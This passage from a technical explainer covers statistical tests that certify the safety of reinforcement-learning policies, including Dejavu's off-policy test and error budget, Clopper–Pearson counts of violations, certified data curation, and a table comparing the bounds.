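The test makes no allowance for this loss, so the proof does not cover these runs. The real bias is probably far smaller than the limit, which assumes the maximum cost at every step wherever the clipping takes effect. The limit also depends on when the loss occurs, and would be about 4 instead of 20 if the loss grew steadily through the HalfCheetah episodes. Adding the full allowance would still use up most or all of the cost limit on that task, so few candidates could pass.

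On IcyLake, with β = 0.99 and 100 steps, the formula for the late-cost allowance gives 36.6, so no policy could meet the limit of 1.4. The paper reports improvement there, so the allowance was presumably left out of those runs, which is reasonable if every episode ends by step 100.

Dejavu also controls the risk over an unlimited series of tests. It divides a total error budget into shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1. Each time a candidate passes, Dejavu releases a new share and also carries that test's level over to the next test. After a refusal, the next candidate can use the same trajectories, because Dejavu fixes the test levels before collecting the trajectories and doesn't use those trajectories to train candidates.

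The experiments had 20 runs per task and a total error budget of 10%, including 2.5% for the possibility that the initial policy was already unsafe. Tangri and Calliess report that Dejavu stayed within this budget on every task and earned more reward than the other methods that stayed safe. Constrained policy optimization, which trained directly in the real environment without such a test, earned the most reward but often deployed policies above the cost limit. The 2015 algorithm by Thomas and colleagues, using a concentration inequality, was safe but hardly improved the policy.

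Twenty runs are too few to confirm a 10% error rate. Even with no unsafe policy in any run, the true rate could be as high as 13.9% at 95% confidence. No method in the comparison with the 2015 algorithm used a t bound. The comparison is also weak evidence about the bounds it did include, because each Dejavu candidate had about 4 million steps of training in a simulator, while each of the 2015 algorithm's candidates came from a single policy update on 64 real episodes.

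The paper's data-cost formula shows how much the range still matters. For a candidate whose expected weighted cost lies a distance g below the limit d, the average number of trajectories needed to pass is at least

2 × ln(1/δ) × (b − d) / g

On HalfCheetah, b is about 272 and the first test's level is about 0.019. A candidate with zero cost would need at least 420 trajectories on average, and one with an expected cost of 2.5 would need about 850. The experiments allowed 1,024 new trajectories per test. Dejavu used 9.6 million of the 10 million real steps available on this task, and Tangri and Calliess name sample efficiency as its main limitation.

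In the two-action example with ten steps, the same formula and a matching upper limit in the paper give between 33,000 and 66,000 trajectories for a policy whose cost is 0.02 below the threshold. The 66,000 figure assumes an ideal stake that the operator could not know in advance. With 90,000 trajectories, the same policy would have about an even chance of passing under the empirical Bernstein bound.

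### Counting violations once the policy can run

When the operator can run the new policy, every weight is 1 and the data are much easier to analyze. If each episode either violates a safety requirement or doesn't, the number of violations has a binomial distribution. The *Clopper–Pearson* upper limit after k violations in n episodes is the failure rate p for which

Pr(at most k violations in n episodes) = δ

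The Clopper-Pearson bound does not rely on a normal approximation. With 200 episodes and no violations, its 95% upper limit on the violation rate is 1.5%, while the t bound is zero. To show with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 5%, an operator needs 59 episodes with no violations, 93 with one, or 124 with two.

These episodes carry the risk that off-policy evaluation is meant to avoid. The limit is therefore most useful after a policy has passed the off-policy test, when it is first used with someone ready to step in. The operator also has to fix the number of episodes beforehand, whereas a betting sequence with b = 1 would allow continuous monitoring.

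The same kind of count can certify data instead of a policy. In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) select apparently safe trajectories from a log and train a policy to imitate them. They label 200 randomly chosen trajectories as safe or unsafe, then use an exact test to check that at most 25% of the selected trajectories are unsafe, with an error probability of 10%. For example, if the selection includes 30 of the labeled trajectories, it passes only if at most four of them are unsafe. When no selection passes, the method uses a Clopper–Pearson lower limit on the safe share of the log to decide how much to keep, and marks the result as uncertified.

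This guarantee covers only the training data. The resulting policies kept their average cost within budget on 12 of 15 benchmark tasks, but Haroon and Fleming measured those costs by running the policies and do not claim a bound on them.

### Choosing among the bounds

All the bounds in the table assume independent trajectories. Those that use logged data also need full support, except the reversed estimate.

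| Bound | What it needs | Miss rate | Data it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student t | Finite variance | Near δ only when n is large relative to the skewness | Similar policies and at least 120 or so costly trajectories with similar weights |
| Skewness-adjusted t, BCa | A sample that includes the important large weights | Approaches δ faster than the t bound's | Moderate skewness and hundreds of trajectories or more |
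| Bootstrap t | At least one costly trajectory | Approaches δ faster than the t bound's | Few failures, if the operator accepts infinite bounds as refusals |
| Hoeffding | A known maximum b and a fixed n | At most δ | Direct runs or very short episodes |
| Empirical Bernstein | A known maximum b and a fixed n | At most δ | Small policy changes, or n much larger than b |
| Betting sequence | A known maximum b | At most δ, at all sample sizes together | Data that arrive in batches |
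| Clipped lower bound on w(1 − G), subtracted from 1 | A known maximum total cost and a fixed n | At most δ | Weights with a huge or unknown maximum, or doubtful support |
| Clopper–Pearson | Runs of the new policy and a fixed n | At most δ | Violation counts during supervised use |
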